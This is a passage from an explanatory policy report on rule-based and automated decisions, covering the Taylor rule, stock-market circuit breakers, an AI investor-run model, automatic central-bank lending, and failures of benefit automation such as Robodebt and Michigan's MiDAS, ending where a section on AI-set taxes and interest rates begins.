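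In a normal year, inflation is 2 per cent and the output gap is zero, so the formula gives 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 3 per cent, the formula gives 5.5 per cent. The interest rate has to rise by more than inflation because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, which would push prices up further.

Taylor started with rules that economic models identified as optimal, some of which contained hundreds of variables. *Simple monetary rules* (Taylor, 2021) reports that rules with two variables performed nearly as well. Simple rules also held up better when the model behind them was wrong, because nobody had tuned them to its details.

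### When the formula gives a rate below zero

In the second quarter of 2020, American output was 11 per cent below potential and core inflation was about 1 per cent. The formula gives:

1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−11) + 1 = −3

The Federal Reserve had already cut its rate almost to zero. It could not go far below that, because people can hold cash instead of paying a bank to keep their money.

Small changes to the formula or its inputs give very different interest rates. *The Fed's Monetary Policy Response to the Current Crisis* (Rudebusch, May 2009) estimated the weights from the Fed's past decisions and calculated a rate of −5 per cent for the end of 2009. Federal Reserve staff (July 2020) used Taylor's weights but lowered the neutral rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The table compares both results with those from Taylor's original formula.

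| Period | Version of the rule | Interest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | Weights estimated from past Fed decisions | −5 |
| 2009 | Taylor's original, with CBO's later output gap | 0.7 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | Taylor's original, with CBO's later output gap | −3.0 |
| Third quarter of 2020 | Neutral rate of 0.5, July projections | −1.5 |
| Third quarter of 2020 | Neutral rate of 2, July projections | 0.0 |

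The pandemic figures also treat all the lost output as a shortage of demand. Tatar and Wieland argue in *Taylor Rules and the Inflation Surge* (2024) that this made the rate look too negative, because closed workplaces had also reduced supply. If potential output had temporarily fallen by 4 per cent, as Dynan and Elmendorf assumed in their simulation, the output gap would have been about −7 per cent and the formula would have given −1 per cent instead of −3. The Philadelphia Fed's *Using Rules for Benchmarking* left out its usual comparison of rules in June 2020, partly because its model's data included no similar event.

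The formula provides no alternative when it produces a negative interest rate. One extension of the rule keeps a running total of the cuts that the central bank could not make, then holds the rate down until it has made up for them. Tatar and Wieland report that the original rule implied raising rates by 2012, and the extended one in 2014. The Federal Reserve first raised its rate in December 2015. Before then, it had also bought huge amounts of government bonds and mortgage securities to lower long-term interest rates. The original formula does not cover such purchases.

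### What officials knew at the time

The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the Taylor rule produces considerably different interest rates when it is calculated with the figures officials had at the time rather than later, revised ones. Much of the difference comes from estimates of the output gap, which also cause problems in budget rules. If officials think output is 4 percentage points further below potential than it really is, the formula gives an interest rate 2 percentage points too low. Orphanides argued that officials made this kind of mistake in the 1970s, and that following the rule would therefore not have prevented much of that decade's inflation.

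Even a forecast for the next few months can change quickly. In May 2020, a formula using Fed staff projections gave an interest rate of −2.20 per cent for the third quarter. By July, it gave −1.54 per cent, mainly because the staff expected a narrower output gap.

Another rule avoids some of these estimates by starting from the previous interest rate and adjusting it for inflation and the change in the output gap. It doesn't require an estimate of the neutral rate, and a constant error in the estimated gap cancels out. But because output was rebounding, the rule gave a rate of 1.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 and 3.8 per cent in the fourth. Unemployment was still around 9 per cent that summer, so a large rate rise would have been a serious mistake.

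Orphanides (2015), in *Fear of Liftoff*, suggests that the Fed adopt a simple rule and review it periodically. Officials could then update the neutral rate, for instance, without choosing a new approach at every meeting. Bad data would still be a problem between reviews.

### Systematic or automatic policy

In 2015 Taylor argued publicly about the rule with Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until the previous year. Taylor said the Fed had kept rates too low from 2003 to 2005 and again after the financial crisis, and that the earlier low rates had helped inflate the housing bubble.

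Bernanke replied in Brookings' *The Taylor Rule* that this conclusion depended on the version of the formula. When he measured inflation by core consumer prices and doubled the weight on the output gap, the modified rule closely matched the Fed's actual rate in 2003–05. For most of the period after the crisis, it gave a rate well below zero.

Bernanke concluded that monetary policy should be "systematic, not automatic". Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee disagree about the output gap and the neutral rate, and he thought that forcing them to agree on a single figure would shut down useful debate.

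In a response published by the Hoover Institution, Taylor agreed that policy should not be mechanical. He had already written in his 1993 paper that operating the rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". He wanted the Fed to state a strategy for setting its interest rate. He argued that uncertainty about the output gap is no reason to reject a rule, because officials need to estimate the gap under discretion too. He also objected that doubling one of the rule's weights can radically change the result. Inflation was about 2 per cent in both 1997 and 2003, but the Fed's rate was 5.5 per cent in 1997 and 1 per cent in 2003.

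Bernanke had also said that the Fed already had a rule, since it had announced goals for inflation and unemployment. Taylor reasonably replied in *Bernanke Says “The Fed Has a Rule.” But It's Only Constrained Discretion* (Economics One, 2015) that a goal does not specify how the central bank will set its interest rate.

So neither of them wanted an automatic rule, but they disagreed about how far the Fed should commit itself in advance and explain its departures from a rule. A bill in Congress, which did not become law, would have made the Fed use Taylor's original formula as a benchmark. Money and Banking's *Policy rules* (2016) objected that this was unwise because estimates of output and potential output undergo large revisions. Since 2017 the Fed has published the results of several rules in its regular report to Congress, but its officials remain free to ignore them.

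There is some evidence for following the rules more closely. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compares actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates that rules would have set, using the data available at the time, and finds that economies were more stable when policy was closer to a rule. The study uses the timing of changes to argue that the policy caused the stability, but central banks also find it easier to follow a formula in calm times. The inflation of 2021 offers more direct evidence. The rules clearly pointed to higher rates that year, according to Tatar and Wieland, but the Fed waited until March 2022 and then had to raise its rate by more than 5 percentage points.

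### How AI blurs the indicators

The AI boom makes the formula's inputs harder to interpret. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argues that AI is changing demand and supply at the same time. Data-centre construction and rising share prices increase demand now. If AI makes workers more productive, it will also increase what the economy can supply, but nobody knows by how much or when.

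Suppose inflation is 2 per cent and output is 2 per cent higher than officials expected. If the cause is extra demand, the output gap is 2 and the Taylor rule gives 5 per cent. If AI has raised potential output by the same amount, the gap is zero and the rule gives 4. Faster growth might also raise the neutral rate by half a point, and the right rate would then be 4.5. Officials cannot tell from the output figure alone which of these three rates is right.

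Unemployment is also becoming harder to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues find that between 2023 and 2025 it rose by an average of 0.75 points in countries well prepared for AI but stayed flat in others. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. If weak demand caused the rise, the Fed's version of the Taylor rule, which uses unemployment, would lower the interest rate by 0.75 points. If workers lack the skills for new jobs, the natural rate of unemployment may have risen instead, and a cut would mostly add to inflation.

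Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, argues that AI can change how prices respond to supply and demand even when the usual measures of spare capacity stay the same. The weights in an old interest-rate formula could then be wrong, even if the estimate of the output gap is correct.

Aldasoro and colleagues recommend moving gradually as new data arrive. That reduces the damage from a wrong estimate, but moving too slowly can also do harm, as it did when the Fed responded late after 2021. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* reports that Fed chairman Kevin Warsh has set up task forces on AI, inflation measurement and economic data, which are due to report by the end of 2026. Their work matters as much for discretion as for rules, because officials use the same uncertain figures for both.

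### Market-wide trading halts

Stock exchanges use a fixed formula to halt trading without a new human decision. American exchanges introduced these market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. The halts give investors time to check the news, find cash and place orders to buy. China introduced its own circuit breakers but dropped them after four days.

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
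|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| Movement that counts | Falls from the previous close | Rises or falls from the previous close |
| First threshold | 7%: 15-minute halt | 5%: 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 13%: 15-minute halt | 7%: market closes for the day |
| Third threshold | 20%: market closes for the day | None |

The first two American thresholds stop applying at 3.25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. The S&P 500 reached the first threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index closed 12 per cent down on 16 March, but its fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of the four days.

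China's trading-halt system took effect on 4 January 2016, and the market hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January, shares fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, they fell to the second threshold in about two minutes, which closed the market before 10 a.m. for the rest of the day. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

One explanation is that investors sell faster when a trading halt is near, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash today and sees the market 6 per cent down may sell at once, because trading will halt at 7 per cent. Those sales push the market closer to the threshold and give others the same reason to hurry. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalised this argument in 1994.

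The two minutes of trading in China fit the theory well, and so does an earlier American case. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points. When it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes and reached the threshold that closed the market. But both markets were also reacting to bad news, and Shanghai's main index still fell by more than 5 per cent on 11 January 2016, after China had dropped its halts.

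Studies of price limits on individual shares have more observations. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The American halts of March 2020 are a poor test of this effect, because three of them came within about five minutes of the opening, after prices had already fallen sharply overnight.

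The evidence is too mixed to reject halts altogether. But it suggests that China set its thresholds too close together, and that closing a market for the day gives investors a stronger reason to rush than a 15-minute pause does.

### Runs by investors who use AI

A halt on one exchange may not stop investors from selling elsewhere. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, think AI systems could anticipate halts and find ways around them in other markets. They also offer a model, updated in July 2025, of how AI could make a run more likely.

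In the model, each investor chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the largest share the system can withstand. If θ = 0.25, for example, the system fails when more than a quarter of investors run. Running earns nothing. Staying costs c, and earns b if there is no crisis.

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. An investor who stays gains 6 if the system survives and loses 4 if it fails. The investor doesn't know how many others will run, and at the tipping point treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance of survival is then θ, so staying is worth 10θ − 4, which is zero when θ is 0.4, or c/b. Investors run when θ is below that level and stay when it is above.

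Danielsson and Uthemann then add a difference in speed. Humans who try to run succeed only some of the time, while AI investors always get out. The threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

- θ* is the level of resilience below which a run occurs.
- c/b is the cost of staying divided by what it brings in if there is no crisis.
- μ is the share of investors that are AI systems.
- p is the chance that a human who tries to run succeeds.

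If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the results are:

| AI share of investors, μ | Run threshold, θ* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.30 |
| All | 0.40 |

At the same resilience of 0.25, a financial system is safe when all the investors are human but suffers a run when half of them are AI systems.

In this formula, the danger comes entirely from speed. If humans could also get out every time, p would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.40 whatever the share of AI. Any technology that speeds up withdrawals would therefore have the same effect. The model also assumes AI investors have more precise information. This doesn't change the threshold, but it makes investors act together, so that either nearly everyone stays or nearly everyone runs. If AI systems rely on the same public data, the same conditions can lead to either outcome, depending on what each system expects the others to do.

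This is a theory that no financial crisis has tested. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when simpler trading programs withdrew from the market together and made a sudden fall worse. That supports their concern about speed, but it is weak evidence of how more capable AI systems would behave. They expect AI to absorb small shocks and make large ones worse, so a long calm period would not be good evidence that the danger is low.

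### Lending without human intervention

Central banks normally decide case by case whether to offer emergency loans. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this will be too slow if a crisis that once took days unfolds in minutes. They propose lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross a threshold announced in advance.

A known price floor could also prevent some runs from starting. Suppose a bond normally trades at 100, and investors fear that a wave of forced sales will push it down to 70. Each investor has a reason to sell at 95 before the others do. If everyone knows that the central bank will step in at 90, betting on a fall to 70 no longer pays off, and investors have less reason to fear holding the bond.

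The same reasoning applies in the model. Suppose emergency loans halve the loss from staying in the market during a crisis, from 4 to 2, while the gain without a crisis stays at 6. In a market of only AI investors, the point at which staying becomes worthwhile then falls from 0.40 to 0.25. This works only if investors know about the facility beforehand and believe it will open.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) say in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* that the facility might have to serve large investment firms as well as banks, since those firms can also start a run. Borrowers would hand over assets as collateral, and the central bank would lend less than the assets were worth. If this discount, called a haircut, were 10 per cent, an asset worth $100 would secure a loan of $90.

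They also describe a second kind of facility, in which the central bank's own AI system chooses the intervention. This is a much larger step than using a fixed trigger, which investors can read in advance. Investors would have to guess what the AI system would do, which weakens the reassurance that a price floor is supposed to provide.

### Moral hazard and manipulation

Guaranteed help encourages people to take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. An investment firm that knows it can always borrow from the facility against its bonds may buy more of them with borrowed money, just as people may build on a flood plain if the government promises them a levee.

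Haircuts and a high interest rate make emergency loans less attractive. Investors who saw the rescues of 2008 and 2020 will also expect another one if the central bank keeps its discretion. Taylor argued in 2021 that the 2008 bailouts made the crisis worse because few people knew what to expect next. A facility with published terms at least lets the central bank set the price of its loans before it is under pressure.

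An automatic trigger for emergency lending is hard to protect from manipulation. Suppose a lending facility opens when a bond's price falls to 90, and the bond now trades at 91. A firm with a large holding could sell a small amount to push the price below 90, then borrow on favourable terms against the rest. This is easiest in markets with little trading, which are also the ones most likely to need help. Officials could base the trigger on a broad index or an average price over several hours, but an average would delay the loans and lose much of the speed that justified automation.

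Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that private AI systems will search for weaknesses in financial regulations. A published trigger would be an obvious target.

A central bank can't tell from the price alone why an asset has become cheaper. Sound assets sometimes fall in price because everyone needs cash at once, but in 2008 many mortgage securities fell because homeowners were not going to repay their loans. A fixed price floor would have passed much of that loss to the public.

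### The improvised rescues of 2008 and 2020

The Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2008 went well beyond any existing plan. In the speech *Monetary Policy in the Financial Crisis*, Fed vice chairman Kohn (2009) described lending to institutions and markets that the Fed had not supported before. A facility designed in 2006 would probably have covered ordinary banks but missed many of the other lenders in trouble.

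The San Francisco Fed (2010) reported that the special lending facilities had incurred no credit losses and had closed by early 2010. Borrowers left as private loans became available again, so the loan terms acted as an end condition. Even Taylor, who criticized much of the Fed's discretion, praised its emergency lending during the panic of autumn 2008.

In March 2020 the Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in two weeks, compared with more than a year in the earlier crisis, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War*. It also saved time by reopening several types of facility that officials had already designed in 2008. But it had no ready-made programme for buying corporate bonds and had to create one, which it announced on 23 March.

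Companies' borrowing costs fell well before the Fed bought its first corporate bonds in May. The Fed had announced that it could spend up to $750 billion, but it eventually bought about $14 billion. This is good evidence that a promise to support a market can calm it without much spending. It is weaker evidence for activating such support automatically, because investors were responding to a decision officials had just made about a particular crisis.

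Congress would also have to change the law before emergency lending beyond banks could start automatically, because the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval for such programmes since 2010.

Automatic lending is easiest to defend for banks that offer government bonds as collateral, because the central bank can value those bonds quickly and is unlikely to lose money on them. For riskier assets and other borrowers, the central bank could publish the terms in advance but let officials decide when to start lending. Officials might not have time to decide in a run that lasts minutes. A trading halt could give them more time, provided investors could not sell in another market instead.

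## Automatic decisions about individual people

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, but a benefits agency decides individual cases. Like England's exam formula in 2020, its rules can be right on average and wrong for many people. Suppose the agency overpays 50,000 people by $100 and underpays another 50,000 by the same amount. Its total spending is right, but it has made 100,000 wrong decisions, and half of the recipients are short of money they were entitled to.

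The person affected may also be unable to contest the result, because they don't know how the agency calculated it or no longer have the papers to disprove it. The law usually entitles them to reasons and a chance to object, whereas a central bank doesn't have to explain its decisions to each borrower. Fixed rules, not AI systems, caused the failures in Australia and Michigan described below.

### How Robodebt created false debts

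Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits from people who had also earned wages. It began with pilots in 2015, and the government stopped using the scheme's central calculation in November 2019. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no AI.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

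1. The benefits department took the person's yearly wages from tax records.
2. Its computer divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

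Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight (in Australian dollars) for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* gives the 2017 rules for the main unemployment benefit. A single adult received $538.80 a fortnight. The first $104 of income made no difference, the next $150 reduced the payment by 50 cents per dollar, and anything above $254 reduced it by 60 cents per dollar. Applying those rates to the whole period gives:

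averaged income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

reduction = 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = $522.60

false debt = 13 × 522.60 = $6,793.80

This person owed nothing, but with the 10 per cent penalty the scheme could add, the bill would have come to $7,473. The average adds up to the correct income for the year but is wrong for every fortnight.

Cases like this were common. Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing on Austaxpolicy, found that at most 10 per cent of benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. Among young people the share was below 3 per cent.

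### Why objections did not stop it

Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with minimal staff time, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). People had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would reply online.

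Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 Robodebt pilots. The Royal Commission concluded from the pilot results that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60 per cent of the planned cases, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead, and by late January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Some had logged on and confirmed their yearly wages because the figure was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

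Successful appeals cancelled individual debts without changing the rule. Several members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The government changed course only after two people sued in the Federal Court and its own senior lawyer, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt.

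In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that four others had not.

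### What Robodebt cost

The government had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. Instead it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The two sums probably overlap, because *Accountability and justice* puts all the false debts at $1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Other counts of the people affected exceed 500,000.

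A first settlement paid about $112 million in 2022. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and the total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

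The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out flat payments of $350 to $1,750, or an individual assessment for people who could show greater harm. Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, up to 13 years after the debts were raised (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided many cases of suspected unemployment-benefit fraud in Michigan without staff review. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, it spread a worker's wages evenly over the weeks of a quarter. It then sent the worker a questionnaire and treated a missing or late reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

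A mismatch between two records may show that someone was overpaid, but the records can't show intent, which fraud also requires. The state reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The 93 per cent figure comes from an early batch of fully automated decisions. *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the complete review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the state had reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases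 may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Even in the cases involving staff, a 44 per cent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

The agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015. A $20 million settlement took nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

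Australia made a different mistake with its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes jobseekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. After repeated failures, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the computer cancelled their payment, and they lost four weeks of income and had to apply again.

Until April 2022 the law required the government to cancel or reduce the payment in such cases. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so that officials could consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the resulting cancellations were unlawful. The employment department's policy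 staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

There were 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the department paused them in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of those affected were Indigenous Australians, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445. The Ombudsman criticized the department for making people find old information to claim more when the government had made the error.

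These numbers are much smaller than Robodebt's, but the case is instructive because an official looked at every file and considered only what the old law required. A rule can also become unlawful without any change to its code, so someone has to check it whenever the law changes.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted two other parts of the system on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that officials had not shown the process was now fair and lawful. It says the restarted rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The penalties the Ombudsman examined should return in early 2027. The department's head, Duggan, writes in *Update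 on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government has committed to human involvement in key decisions.

### Automatic decisions that work

Many governments make far more automatic decisions than Robodebt did, with little trouble. In Denmark, the tax authority fills in people's tax returns using income figures that employers and banks report, and most people only need to check the result. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authority audited at random. Evasion was close to zero for income someone else reported, but substantial for income taxpayers reported themselves.

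Robodebt also used employers' reports, but it used yearly totals to assess Australian benefits that depended on fortnightly income. A yearly total doesn't show how much someone earned in each fortnight. It works for income tax because that tax depends on income over the whole year.

Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Tax Filing*, tested pre-filling on American tax returns for 2019 and found that the government could have filled in only 41 to 48 per cent of them accurately. Accuracy was lower for people with high incomes, dependants or a spouse. Taxpayers therefore need to be able to correct the draft. The study also estimated that 12 million people who had not filed a return were due $9 billion in refunds.

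Child benefit is an even simpler case because the conditions are few and factual, and official registers already contain most of the information needed to check them. Norway pays it without an application for most children born in the country. Austria has done something similar since 2015, using birth and residence records, and asks parents for more information when the records aren't enough to decide.

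### Whether granting is safer than taking away

Agencies have good reason to let computers approve clear cases and send possible refusals to an official. A wrongly granted payment loses the public some money, while a wrongly cancelled one may leave somebody unable to pay the rent. The agency can correct the cancellation later, but the person still has to live through the weeks in between.

Wrongful payments still cost money. In 2020 the American government sent about $1.4 billion in stimulus payments to nearly 1.1 million dead people, according to GAO. That was roughly half a per cent of the $269 billion it had paid out by the end of May, a tolerable loss for getting the money out quickly. Errors in pandemic unemployment benefits were far more expensive, partly because some programmes relied on claimants' own statements. Granting payments automatically is much safer when the facts come from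 a reliable record.

The harder problem is that a government may later reclaim money it overpaid, leaving the recipient in debt. Britain's Carer's Allowance supports people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone. In 2024–25, a carer who earned even £1 above the limit of £151 a week lost the whole £81.90 benefit. Going £1 over every week for a year would have brought in an extra £52 in wages and left the carer owing £4,258.80. The Department for Work and Pensions received earnings data from the tax authority but did not check many of the resulting warnings, so overpayments built up for months or years. In November 2025, an independent review led by Liz Sayce found that the guidance on averaging irregular earnings had also been wrong. The government agreed to reassess past cases and expected to reduce or cancel the debts of about 26,000 carers.

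Some automatic reductions work well. Universal Credit falls as earnings rise, and for most employees the monthly wage data match the monthly benefit calculation. But Danielle Johnson's employer paid wages early when payday fell on a weekend, so the system counted two salaries in one month and none in the next. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions' refusal to adjust for this was irrational.

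So granting is generally safer for the person, but only if the agency catches its mistakes early and treats recovering an overpayment as a new decision that needs its own evidence. Robodebt, a system for recovering alleged overpayments, required less evidence than the officials who had previously investigated such cases.

### Legal limits

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers fixed formulas as well as AI, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national laws that include safeguards.

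In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited government agencies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the computer's result. A bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency calculated their score. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that the person affected must receive an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over the formula is not enough.

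Germany's Administrative Procedure Act also allows a fully automated official decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Under that test, Australia's cancellations could have run automatically while the law used the word "must", but not after Parliament changed it to "may". Britain has loosened its restrictions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

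American law relies more on the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. It has never settled whether people applying for a benefit have the same protection, so the law also treats taking a benefit away as more serious than refusing to grant one. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people MiDAS had accused could sue the state for damages. The plaintiffs said the agency had taken their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

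Australia is still writing its general rules. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their computer programs make using personal information. This will help people find out that a computer was involved, but it won't give them a right to a human decision. Parliament required a set of digital protections for jobseekers in 2022. The employment department drafted them and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023, but postponed them after the Royal Commission reported. It consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and has not yet adopted it.

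### AI in benefit claims in 2026

In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six American states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as some nerve-stimulator implants and knee operations. The AI can help approve a request quickly, but a qualified clinician must review any refusal. But the companies have a reason to refuse requests, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't cover care.

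Britain's benefits department has used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, to flag requests for Universal Credit advances that may be fraudulent. An official makes the final decision. An internal assessment from February 2024 found that the system selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. These differences don't prove that the selections were wrong, but even honest claimants may wait longer for money while officials investigate.

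The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties matter more for AI than they would have for Robodebt. Anyone with a year's payslips could show that Robodebt's averaging had produced a false debt, but a claimant can't repeat a neural network's calculation and may not know which fact to dispute. An agency shouldn't let a system refuse or withdraw a benefit unless the agency can give the claimant a specific reason that they can check.

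## Letting an AI system set a policy lever itself

An AI system could set a tax rate or an interest rate itself, instead of advising the person who sets it. Governments have very little experience with this. The evidence comes mainly from simulated economies and from tests of AI agents doing other kinds of work.

### Five degrees of delegation

A government can hand over part of a decision and keep the rest. Suppose Congress wants the payroll tax, which employers take out of wages, to fall in recessions. An AI system could:

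1. measure the indicator, for example by estimating this week's unemployment from job adverts and payroll records;
2. advise officials, who then decide whether to cut the tax;
3. execute a fixed formula, such as a cut of 1 point for every 1-point rise in unemployment;
4. choose any rate within a legal band, say from 4 to 7 per cent;
5. choose whatever rate it calculates to be best.

The AI system makes the decision only in the last two cases. Ordinary software can run a fixed formula more cheaply and reliably than an AI system can, so AI helps with fixed formulas only if the inputs are messy, such as scanned documents.

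An AI system that only advises officials can end up making the decision, without any change in the law. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes officials who can't follow how a system forms its picture of the economy. If the system offers them one sensible option and one that looks disastrous, they may have no choice but to accept its advice.

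### What governments do now

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses AI to measure and advise. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model of inflation that has been part of the bank's preparations for interest-rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model uses 60 variables, such as wages and the prices that firms expect to charge. Its many decision trees sort past periods by their economic conditions, and inflation in the periods most like the present is used to estimate a range of likely outcomes. Economists can compare their own forecast with this range to see whether it looks too low or too high.

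The ECB reported that, for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the model's range. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one year, and two of the four economists who reported them helped develop the model. The ECB's Governing Council still sets the interest rate.

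The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further. In April 2026 its government announced that AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, would run half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The announcement gives targets but no results, and doesn't specify whether agents will set any tax or benefit rate. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new systems, which gives them a reason to automate decisions before knowing the error rate. The government also promises to introduce the agents in phases and assess their performance along the way.

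Officials from several countries formed a group in 2026 to work out how governments should use AI agents. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems that pursue complex goals over long periods while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. This corresponds to letting an AI system choose a policy setting within a band fixed by law. The group thinks agents could be valuable to governments, but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

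### Learned taxes and interest rates

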